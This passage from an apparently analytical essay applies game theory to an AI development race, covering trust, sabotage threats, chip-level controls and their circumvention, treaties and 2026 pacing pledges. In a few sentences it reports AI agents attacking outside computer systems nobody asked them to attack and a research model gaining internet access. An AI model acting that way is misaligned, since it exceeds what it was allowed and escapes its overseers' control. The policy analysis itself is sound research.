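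Past restraint is stronger evidence of sincerity when the temptation to defect was large. With the last step ten rounds away, the imitator would lose about 18 points by revealing itself, so its refusal of an ordinary gain of 2 proves nothing. Refusing a gain of more than 18 would be real evidence. So would restraint when B believed that nobody could detect a defection, because an imitator holds back only when it thinks others are watching. Such evidence usually emerges late, if at all, and a rival that suspects a trap will behave well anyway.

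### The people inside an organization

A company or government may not act as a single calculating player. Thousands of people work for a large developer, and many have motives that don't change with each calculation about the race. Years of restraint may attract employees who believe in it and give them the procedures and positions to defend it. Leaders who had only pretended to be committed to restraint might then find that their staff refused to abandon it at the last step.

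A hidden project would also be hard to keep secret. If it needs 50 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, it has only a 36% chance of staying secret. Andreoni and Miller's altruists and the steady cooperators in Mao's month-long experiment suggest that people willing to give something up to cooperate are not rare.

This is a good reason to expect more restraint from organizations than the model predicts, but a weaker one if the last step requires few people. Leaders can choose willing staff for a secret project and keep the others uninformed. If AI systems did most of the research, five people might be enough, and the project would stay secret 90% of the time. If staff believe that the rival is about to race, loyalty to a cause could also make them more willing to race first. In Kagel and McGee's experiment, teams defected earlier than individuals.

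### A rival that might never stop

In the model by Kreps and colleagues, players cooperate because the rival might be better than someone who calculates only their own gain. In the second half of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that fear the rival may be worse. Each firm wants to stop for good if the other does, but may learn that the other has stopped only after a delay.

The main example assumes an extremely dangerous technology. If the rates are read as yearly, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 times. When both firms are known to be rational, endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. With shorter delays, both firms stop in every equilibrium. This threshold is higher when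 the technology is more dangerous, and lower when progress is more profitable or the firms are less patient.

Doubt about the rival makes stopping much harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In the AI race, this could be a government so sure of a permanent prize, or of the technology's safety, that nothing would make it hold back. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give the following results.

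| Trust | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and seldom race forever |

There are two cut-offs for trust because rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope the other follows, which requires more trust. At moderate trust, neither firm will stop first, so they stop only if each expects the other to stop at the same time. At high trust, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems unlikely to.

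Fudenberg and Koh prove a limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever when trust is above the upper cut-off. In this illustration, that chance is at most 4.4% at 50% trust and 0.3% at 80% trust. But the limit applies only when both firms are rational. At 50% trust, three pairs in four include at least one firm that never stops, which makes disaster certain whatever the other firm does.

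As firms become able to observe each other faster, restraint can first weaken and then strengthen. A firm that has agreed to stop at a set time can instead keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped. If the rival did stop, stopping on time is worth 10, while waiting for proof is worth about 5.5 with a two-year delay and 8.1 with a six-month delay. Faster observation reduces the loss from waiting and so makes it more tempting, but neither firm stops if both wait.

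The same news also makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. Stopping first against such a rival is worth 3.2 with a two-year observation delay and 6.3 with a six-month delay. Once observation is fast enough, a firm will stop without waiting for proof.

At a trust level of about 8%, rational firms can stop together if the average observation delay is longer than 2.3 years. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium leads to disaster. Below seven months, firms become willing to go first, and endless racing is no longer certain. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse. In this illustration, the problem arises only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. At higher trust levels, as the delay shortens, firms become willing to go first before waiting becomes too tempting. When both firms are known to be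 rational, faster observation does not cause this problem.

Firms need some trust to stop racing, even if they can observe each other. If trust was below 4.7%, they would race forever in every equilibrium, even if they noticed immediately when a rival stopped. These cut-offs are so low only because racing is extremely dangerous in the illustration, where disaster takes 12 months of racing on average. If disaster took about 22 months instead, and firms took two years to notice a stop, the same formulas imply that they would race forever unless trust was above 44%.

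## Punishment that still works after one side has won

Once one side has won for good, the other can no longer punish it by racing. A threat can give a defector something to lose again only if the other side can carry it out after the last step, or at least before the winner can use its gain.

In the running example, a side that races alone at the last step has an even chance of the permanent prize, which makes racing worth 54.5. Suppose its rival has some means of undoing a win. It works with probability s and puts both sides back to racing for 1 a round. The defector's chance of keeping the prize falls to 0.5 × (1 − s), and defection is worth

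14 + 81 × 0.5 × (1 − s) = 54.5 − 40.5s.

Restraint is worth 30, so it becomes the better choice once s reaches 24.5/40.5, or about 61%. Threatening to stop the attempt before it succeeds has the same effect if the threatened action would stop 61% of the attempts that would otherwise have won.

| Chance that the punishment works | Value of lone defection | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | restraint fails |
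| 50% | 34.3 | restraint fails |
| 61% | 29.8 | 96% |
| 70% | 26.2 | 46% |
| 80% | 22.1 | 11% |
| 90% | 18.1 | none |

The last column assumes that the loser could undo a win just as often after both sides had raced, and that half of such races still end in disaster. If the chance of undoing a win is above about 84%, a side does better by holding back even if its rival races, because joining in would risk disaster for a win it could rarely keep.

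The punishment must also come quickly, just as a lead that fades by itself must fade quickly. A remedy that takes five rounds comes too late, even if it always works.

### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor model

Nuclear deterrence meets the requirement because a country hit by a surprise attack can still strike back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that AI offers no such second strike. In Tan's model, two rivals each decide when to deploy an AI system that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and its owner gains V; otherwise it causes a disaster in which each side loses D. If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other side has −(1 − π)D. Both sides face the same expected loss from disaster, so deploying first is better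 than deploying second whenever V exceeds I/π.

In Tan's nuclear standoff, a country that waits stays safe, so the risk of disaster counts only against striking. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Suppose I is 10, the damage D is 100 and π is one half. A country would strike first only for a prize above 120, whereas an AI developer would rather deploy first than second for any prize above 20. Doubling the damage raises the nuclear threshold to 220 but leaves the AI threshold at 20. With the original damage, a developer that deploys for a prize between 20 and 120 expects to lose, but expects to lose more by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

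An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same argument to the United States and China. It argues that moving first brings such a large advantage that deterrence breaks down, and each side has reason to launch an unfinished system before the other can.

The disaster cancels out only because the model compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. With a prize of 100, deploying first is worth −10 and coming second −50, but if neither side deploys, both get 0. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will accelerate. The model shows that fear of a shared disaster cannot replace punishment once both sides expect a deployment, but a threat that changed this expectation could still work.

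### Stopping a project before it wins

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose such a threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that this is preemption, not retaliation, so the threatened state needs no weapon that would survive its own defeat. The threat can work even if the rival can't tell who sabotaged it, as long as it expected the disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects vulnerable because these depend on large, conspicuous data centers and fragile supply chains, and most developers have weak security.

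Critics doubt there would be time. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not hold back progress. Hendrycks and Khoja report his concern that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. They answer that most projections allow months to years, and that better monitoring would let states set an earlier red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and ability to disrupt them.

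*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr of RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A side that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it, and the threat would then fail against the projects that are most important to stop.

Sabotage may also do the defector too little harm to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers who point out that a state forced to stop loses about as much as one that stops voluntarily. In the running example, even perfect sabotage would not deter a defector that expected both sides to return to restraint afterward, because a forgiven defection is worth 32. The threat works only if sabotage comes early enough to also remove the immediate gain, or leaves the defector worse off than before. Hendrycks and Khoja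 reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that by ignoring warnings it would reveal its intentions while others could still act.

The threat of sabotage encourages restraint only if a state refrains from sabotage when its rival holds back. In the single-round version of Root's model for RAND, both states sabotage each other, and a state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains no protection by slowing down. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers to both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

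Hendrycks and Khoja want to turn unrestrained sabotage into a conditional threat, with agreed red lines, gradual escalation and inspections. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways rivals would see as a major escalation. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. Under this proposal, the United States would disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure, promise not to attack China's, and keep the ability to retaliate against any attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, along with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

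The two approaches are hard to combine, because hardening a project weakens the threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of military attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small advances, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. There would then be no last step, and rivals could keep punishing each other. But if he is wrong, hardening will have removed one of the few ways to stop a winner in time.

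### Limits built into the chips

Chips that blocked forbidden computations would make defecting harder in the first place. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block computations that break agreed rules.

Their model of such an agreement sets the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning an AI race is worth U(W), while losing it or suffering a disaster is worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in disaster, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to defect would win the race. Cooperation is stable if

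U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

| Value of winning | Chance of disaster | Highest chance of winning at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3.3 | 10% | 33% |

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 and 10% reasonable. A defector would then need about three-to-one odds of winning, which they think quick detection could rule out. If the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), or one third when winning is worth 1.5, restraint holds however good those odds are. (They print this limit as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality.)

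The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that care little for further gains and states that value additional territory and resources in full. For the second kind, winning would be worth between 2 and 10. In the running example, the winner gets 10 a round instead of 3, so winning is worth 3.3. Even if the other side noticed a defection at once, the defector would have about an even chance of winning, so detection alone supports restraint only if winning is worth less than about 2.2. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a disaster. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat to disaster, which makes racing somewhat more tempting.

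A state that is already far ahead may not join at all. With the preferred parameter values and an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than cooperation. The follower could offer concessions to make up the difference.

Aarne and Petrie find drawbacks both to chips that only report violations to outsiders and to chips that block violations, though blocking would seem safer. With reporting alone, each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, and a collapse of the agreement could start a sudden and very dangerous race. If the chips block violations instead, a state that finds a way around this can race while its rivals remain bound. Tampering with chips one by one would be slow, but a software flaw could remove the restrictions from huge numbers of them at once. Inspecting finished devices would provide some protection. If inspectors tested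 one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie also propose several other layers of checks.

Many existing chips would lack these controls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable, because inspectors can shut down a monitored facility and only a few companies can make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips gets harder as a violation requires less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, but has located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Not all the rest are hidden, but some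 could be used in a secret project, and better algorithms would let it do more with fewer chips.

The technology is also unfinished. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the mechanisms a treaty would need most are still in research and development. These include on-chip metering, proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches.

### An enforcer stronger than the winner

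Companies, unlike governments, have an authority above them. A court or regulator can fine a company, seize its assets or shut it down, and a competitor that has lost the race can still sue. If the state would take away the winner's system at least 61% of the time, two companies in the running example could hold back. This works only if the state acts while it is still stronger than the winner.

The state must also want to act. A government that fears a foreign rival may prefer to let its own company win. It could instead seize the system and use it, which would deter the company but give the government the advantage the company had sought. Other governments would then have as much reason to race as before.

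Tan suggests taking the penalty in advance. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying a system, and would lose the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The penalty would have to equal twice what one side would lose in a global disaster to remove the suicide region. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help, particularly against disasters that society would survive.

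In the running example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 24.5 points, more than a side earns in eight rounds of mutual restraint. It would also have to keep its value to a side that had won. A company that expected to dominate the world economy might not miss the money, and Tan accepts that it could rationally forfeit the deposit.

Governments would have to create an enforcer. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give an executive council the power to disable chips remotely if it could not verify how a country was using them. Such a council could overrule a powerful member without using an army, but only while that member still needed chips the council could disable.

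Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the superintelligence itself enforce the treaty. Governments would publicly agree that anyone who broke the treaty to build superintelligence should lose more than they gained. If the system turned out roughly aligned with human values, it could use that agreement as a guide to the remedy due. This punishment would still be possible after the defector had built superintelligence. But the defector would train the system and try to make it loyal, so the threat deters only a defector that doubts it can do so.

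### Linking AI to other dealings

Rivals in AI also trade, share research and negotiate over other matters. Each could threaten to end these dealings if the other raced. In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied such links between firms that compete in several markets. Linking identical markets does not help, because a firm that cheats will cheat in all of them, so the gain from cheating grows in proportion to the punishment. Links do help when the future profits at stake in one market are more than enough to keep the firms honest there. The threat of losing those profits can then also deter cheating in a market where the temptation is greater.

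Suppose that in the running example trade is worth t a round to each side, and a side that races alone at the last step loses this trade from the next round on. The lost trade is worth 9t today. It outweighs the 24.5 points gained by defecting only if t is at least about 2.7 a round, almost as much as the 3 from mutual restraint.

That assumes the winner still wants to trade. If winning lets a side make everything it used to buy, it loses nothing when trade ends, so the threat to end trade matters only if its attempt to win fails. To deter the attempt, trade would then have to be worth 5.4 a round. If the attempt were certain to succeed, no amount of trade would deter it.

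The best dealings to link to AI restraint are therefore those that a winner could not replace quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. A country that won the race might need years to build its own, even if its AI was very good at design. If the winner received 1 a round while cut off, the cut-off would have to delay the prize by nine rounds to make restraint worthwhile. That is four and a half years if a round lasts six months.

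### When punishing also hurts the punisher

A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes the other side will carry it out, which is doubtful when doing so would also harm the side that made it. If A races alone, B can expect a payoff of 4.5 by doing nothing, or about 7.2 by sabotaging A's project with a 61% chance of success, as long as the sabotage does not start a war. If a war would leave both with nothing, B should go ahead only if the risk of war is below about 38%. That limit would be 13% if A had only a 20% chance of winning in the first place.

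Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar judgment about real states in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat of sabotage is thus most credible late in the race, when sabotage has the least time to work.

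The risk of war also adds to the deterrent. Suppose sabotage works only half the time but carries a 20% risk of war. Racing alone is then worth 28.4 to A, which is less than restraint, and B can still expect more from sabotage than from doing nothing. But if A races anyway, perhaps because it misjudges B, there is a 20% chance that both lose everything.

Even though B has nothing left to lose once A has won, A can dissuade it from using any remaining means of punishment by offering it a small share of the gains. If punishing A would give B a 61% chance of restoring its income of 1 a round and otherwise leave it with nothing, B should accept any reliable offer above 0.61 a round, which A can make out of its 10 a round. An agreement to share the gains, made before either side wins, would reduce the temptation to race because the loser would still have a valuable future. A similar offer made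 after the win only persuades the loser not to punish.

A trade embargo has the same weakness. After a defeat, B may need its trade income more than ever, so A can expect B to keep trading. The threat is more credible if the embargo would be imposed by other countries that could easily afford the lost income.

A punishment that takes effect automatically does not depend on the loser's resolve. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that lock themselves unless the parties approve a regular software update. If any party can block the update, B can punish A by withholding approval, but B's own chips stop working too. If one party's approval is enough to extend the old version, A can keep its chips running. A possible compromise is a limited mode in which locked chips can still do everyday work but not AI research. B would then lose much less by withholding approval, which would make its threat easier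 to believe. However, Aarne and Petrie expect such a mode to be very hard to build into early versions.

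## Smaller steps and conditional pledges

It is hard to punish a side that has already won. Rivals can avoid this problem if no single advance is large enough to win, because a cheater would then still stand to lose future cooperation.

### Dividing one large act of trust

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the value of smaller steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Each has reason to wait until the other has paid and then keep the money, so neither wants to go first. If they pay in many small installments, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one installment.

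In the running example, restraint is worth 30, while a lone defector with a chance q of winning the permanent prize can expect 14 + 81q. At the last step, where q is 0.5, defection is worth 54.5. At a smaller step, where q is 0.15, it is worth 26.15, so restraint is the better choice. A side that holds back while its rival races also loses less at the smaller step, where it can expect 7.65, compared with 4.5 at the last step.

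A and B would have to divide the last step into at least four pieces. If four equal pieces together give a 50% chance of winning, each gives a chance of about 16%, and defection is worth 26.9. With only three pieces, each gives a chance of about 21%, and defection is worth 30.7.

The division works only if B can see each step and respond before A takes the next. If B notices one round late, A can take two steps alone and collect 5 in both rounds. With a 15% chance of winning at each step, that is worth 38.5 to A, and restraint fails. To allow for the delay, the chance of winning at each step would have to be below about 8.6%, so the last step would have to be divided into eight pieces instead of four.

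AI developers also have less control over the size of each step than Schelling's donors do. A training run may bring a small improvement or a sudden jump, and nobody can be sure beforehand which. Suppose one step in five wins outright and the rest give no chance of winning. A defector that cannot tell them apart has a 20% chance of winning, which makes defection worth 30.2, slightly more than restraint. Occasional jumps can therefore undo the benefit of smaller steps, even if most steps are harmless.

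### Why small steps may still reach the end

Four small steps in a row bring A and B to the same place as one large step. If both know that the fourth step is the last, they will race when they reach it, and backward induction can start from there.

The figure of 26.15 also assumes that after a failed attempt, both sides race for 1 a round and nobody ever wins. If the remaining steps instead lead to the final race, which is worth 23.5 to each side, defecting at a 15% step is worth

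5 + 0.9 × (0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 23.5) = 36.5,

where 100 is the value of getting 10 a round forever. Restraint would then hold only if each step carried a chance of winning below about 6%.

A limit on speed can answer this objection by keeping both sides from reaching the final piece. As with a halt one step short, restraint can last if the chance of reaching the last step stays below about 16% in each round. The limit must not have a fixed end date, because both sides would then know which round was last and could reason backward from it. It could stay in force until independent evaluators are satisfied that developers can control the next system, which might happen soon, much later or never.

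### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

A statement about pacing AI development had 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies by July 28, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later gave the total as 1,171. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

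John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge is useful because a developer has less reason to expect its rivals to race if it knows they see the danger. But the signers promised nothing about how fast their own companies would develop AI, so a company whose staff signed could keep racing without breaking a promise.

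Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its commitments.
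2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators are the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. They make cheating easier to see but do not slow anything down. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

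The heads of rival companies responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through." At Davos in January, Amodei and Hassabis had only said they would like more time. Now the leaders of four companies had endorsed a slower pace, but had not settled how slow it should be or who would check. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government.

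OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons not to call for restraint. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Altman said safety work would delay OpenAI's sale.

Soon afterward, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It did so because a research model had gained limited internet access, not as part of a bargain with its rivals. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer can stop for eleven days and start again, but it gives competitors little idea whether OpenAI would hold back if its systems were working normally and only an agreement required it to.

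### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent recursive self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details: a developer that had built a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

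Without a waiting period, a developer could immediately use each new model to help develop the next, and might take several steps before a rival noticed the first. A waiting period separates the steps, as Schelling's installments do, but rivals can respond only if they learn about the new model during the wait. They may not learn about it if the developer keeps it for internal use. The waiting period therefore works better with evaluators who can report what a company has built.

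The proposed wait would not hold anyone back for long. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are midpoints of wide ranges, and both delays are shorter than a single six-month round. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that this would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout the acceleration. A six-week delay to one large training run would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue.

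These estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, but the proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Although small steps help restraint if rivals can respond to each one, a developer might also use them to avoid the wait, by making many improvements that are each too small to count.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capability levels without better safety measures. A computing limit also suits Schelling's method better, because a regulator can raise it by a few percent at a time, whereas nobody can choose in advance how capable a new model will be. But a better algorithm could still produce a jump in capability under a fixed limit.

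### Whether to pause alone

Through the autumn, people worried about AI also argued over whether a company should stop if its rivals do not. The writer Scott Alexander opposes the idea in *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and he defines the position as one with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes this definition and sums up the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

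1. A worldwide pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. If it doesn't, much of the remaining hope lies with the companies that take safety most seriously.
3. Companies that stop alone, and safety-minded employees who quit, weaken that hope.
4. Pressing them to do so therefore damages the fallback plan, and may even make a worldwide pause less likely.

Mowshowitz thinks the second premise is Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts the third. He thinks reasonable versions of the campaign probably help even if the race continues.

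The numbers in the running example support Alexander if the rival will race whatever happens. At the last step, a side gets 4.5 if it stops alone and 23.5 if it joins the race. The economics blogger Decker (2026) makes a similar point about companies in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company. Decker argues that safety measures take time and money, so a leader needs an advantage to be able to adopt them. If the leaders paused now, in Decker's view, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

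The fallback also has a serious weakness, because it schedules the pause for the point when companies gain most from defecting. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it as a plan for safety-minded companies to race now, widen their lead, and agree on a pause among themselves just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They would then work on safety until their competitors had almost caught up. To pause, each company in the running example would have to turn down an expected 54.5 for 30, after years of racing in which it had seen little restraint from the others.

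They might also have little time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is following such a plan and expects its lead to be less than a month when the pause begins. Vitalik Buterin also objects that the plan depends on each group's belief that it should be the one to win. A rival with the same belief would race for the same reason. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, and his second is a pause among the safest companies. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

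### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a pause. In a better version, a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and starts training again if its rivals do not follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than first negotiating a definition that fits every company.

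Such a trial risks little if it comes early. Suppose A and B are already racing and each gets 1 point a round, which is worth 10 points in total. If A pauses for one round, it gets nothing in that round. If B then joins in restraint, A's total is 0.9 × 30 = 27. If B does not, A resumes racing and its total is 9. A should try the pause if it thinks the chance that B will follow is greater than 1 in 18, or about 6%. At the last step, A would lose 19 points from the same trial if B kept racing, because B would have an even chance of winning before A could resume.

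Irving doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise that it will pause if the others do, even though the promise requires nothing of the company until they agree. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. His own plan has the same difficulty to some extent, because a company that has paused must judge whether its rivals have really followed before deciding whether to resume.

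Misjudgments could be costly. Suppose that in each round there is a 10% chance that one side mistakes the other's restraint for racing, and both then race for good. The value V of restraint is given by

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 10),

which makes it 20.5 instead of 30. That is less than the 26.15 a side can expect from defecting at a step with a 15% chance of winning. For restraint to hold at such a step, the chance of a mistake must be below about 2.6% a round. Embedded evaluators could therefore be valuable even among companies that all mean to keep their promises.

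### How far one country can slow down

A pause among American companies would not cover China. Amodei, who thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. Today's leads are mostly months long, so a domestic slowdown probably would not gain that much time unless the United States also held China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

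Lifland thinks this falls far short. He thinks developers need many years, not one or two, to become confident that they can control superintelligent AI. No plausible American lead is that long, so reducing the risk to a very low level probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing the race.

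This is close to Irving's proposal, with countries in place of companies. A short trial would use up only part of a lead, since in Gan's model a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It is much less certain whether China would follow. A country that is behind has more to gain from taking risks, and an American pause would also help it catch up. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. A lead of months and tighter chip controls might almost provide enough time if it takes one more year, but not if it takes ten.

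### What each pledge would do at the last step

Most of these commitments would help before the last step but do little once a developer reached it.

| Pledge or proposal | When it gives way | Effect at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| July statement | It sets no limit | None |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | If the company ends their access | Others may learn of the step in time |
| Pacing among democracies | When China gets close | Probably none |
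| Anthropic's 14-day wait | If the company ends the experiment | A delay of two weeks |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | If the government shortens or drops it | A longer delay, but only for companies under that law |
| Late pause among the safest companies | When other developers catch up | A pause for as long as the lead lasts |
| Pause that ends if others do not follow | When the company decides that rivals are still racing | None unless every serious rival has joined |

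Pacing among democracies resembles a cut-off strategy, except that it ends when a rival catches up rather than at a chosen round. China can foresee that American restraint will end when the two countries draw level, which is when China would most need to rely on it. A promise to slow down only while ahead may be prudent, but it gives the country behind little reason to slow down too.

A law could do more to restrain companies. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. That power would still work at the last step if the government could detect the project and was willing to stop it. It would not bind the government itself or any other state.

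Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This pledge does not depend on what rivals do, so it could in principle hold at the last step. But outsiders can't check what a company believes, and the company would have to decide that safety was impossible just when it had the most to gain from believing otherwise.

The "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for works differently, because it rewards good conduct immediately. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. In the running example, such rewards could raise the value of restraint without any threat of punishment, but they would have to raise it from 3 to 5.45 a round to outweigh defection at the last step. A company that expected its AI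 to do all its research would also care much less about attracting researchers.

### Telling unraveling from ordinary competition

Cooperation can unravel only if it already exists. In late 2026 Amodei was still proposing rules for a common pace, so a developer that released models as fast as it could was competing normally and breaking no agreement. The same is true of a developer that cuts its prices or buys more chips within an agreed limit.

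Suppose several companies have adopted waiting periods and one shortens its own. If it does so because a competitor has just taken its customers, the cause is commercial pressure, which can arise at any time. If it does so because a competitor has secretly broken the agreement, it is carrying out the punishment meant to deter cheating. The cause is unraveling if nobody has cheated, but the company expects the others to drop their waiting periods once they can automate AI research and wants to move first.

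Timing would help outsiders distinguish commercial pressure from unraveling. Commercial pressure should weaken restraint whenever a company falls behind, whereas unraveling should weaken it as the expected last step gets closer, even among companies that are doing well. Signs of weakening restraint might include companies withdrawing evaluators' access, shortening waiting periods or keeping their best models for their own research. None of these signs is conclusive, since a company may also keep a model to itself because it is too dangerous to release.

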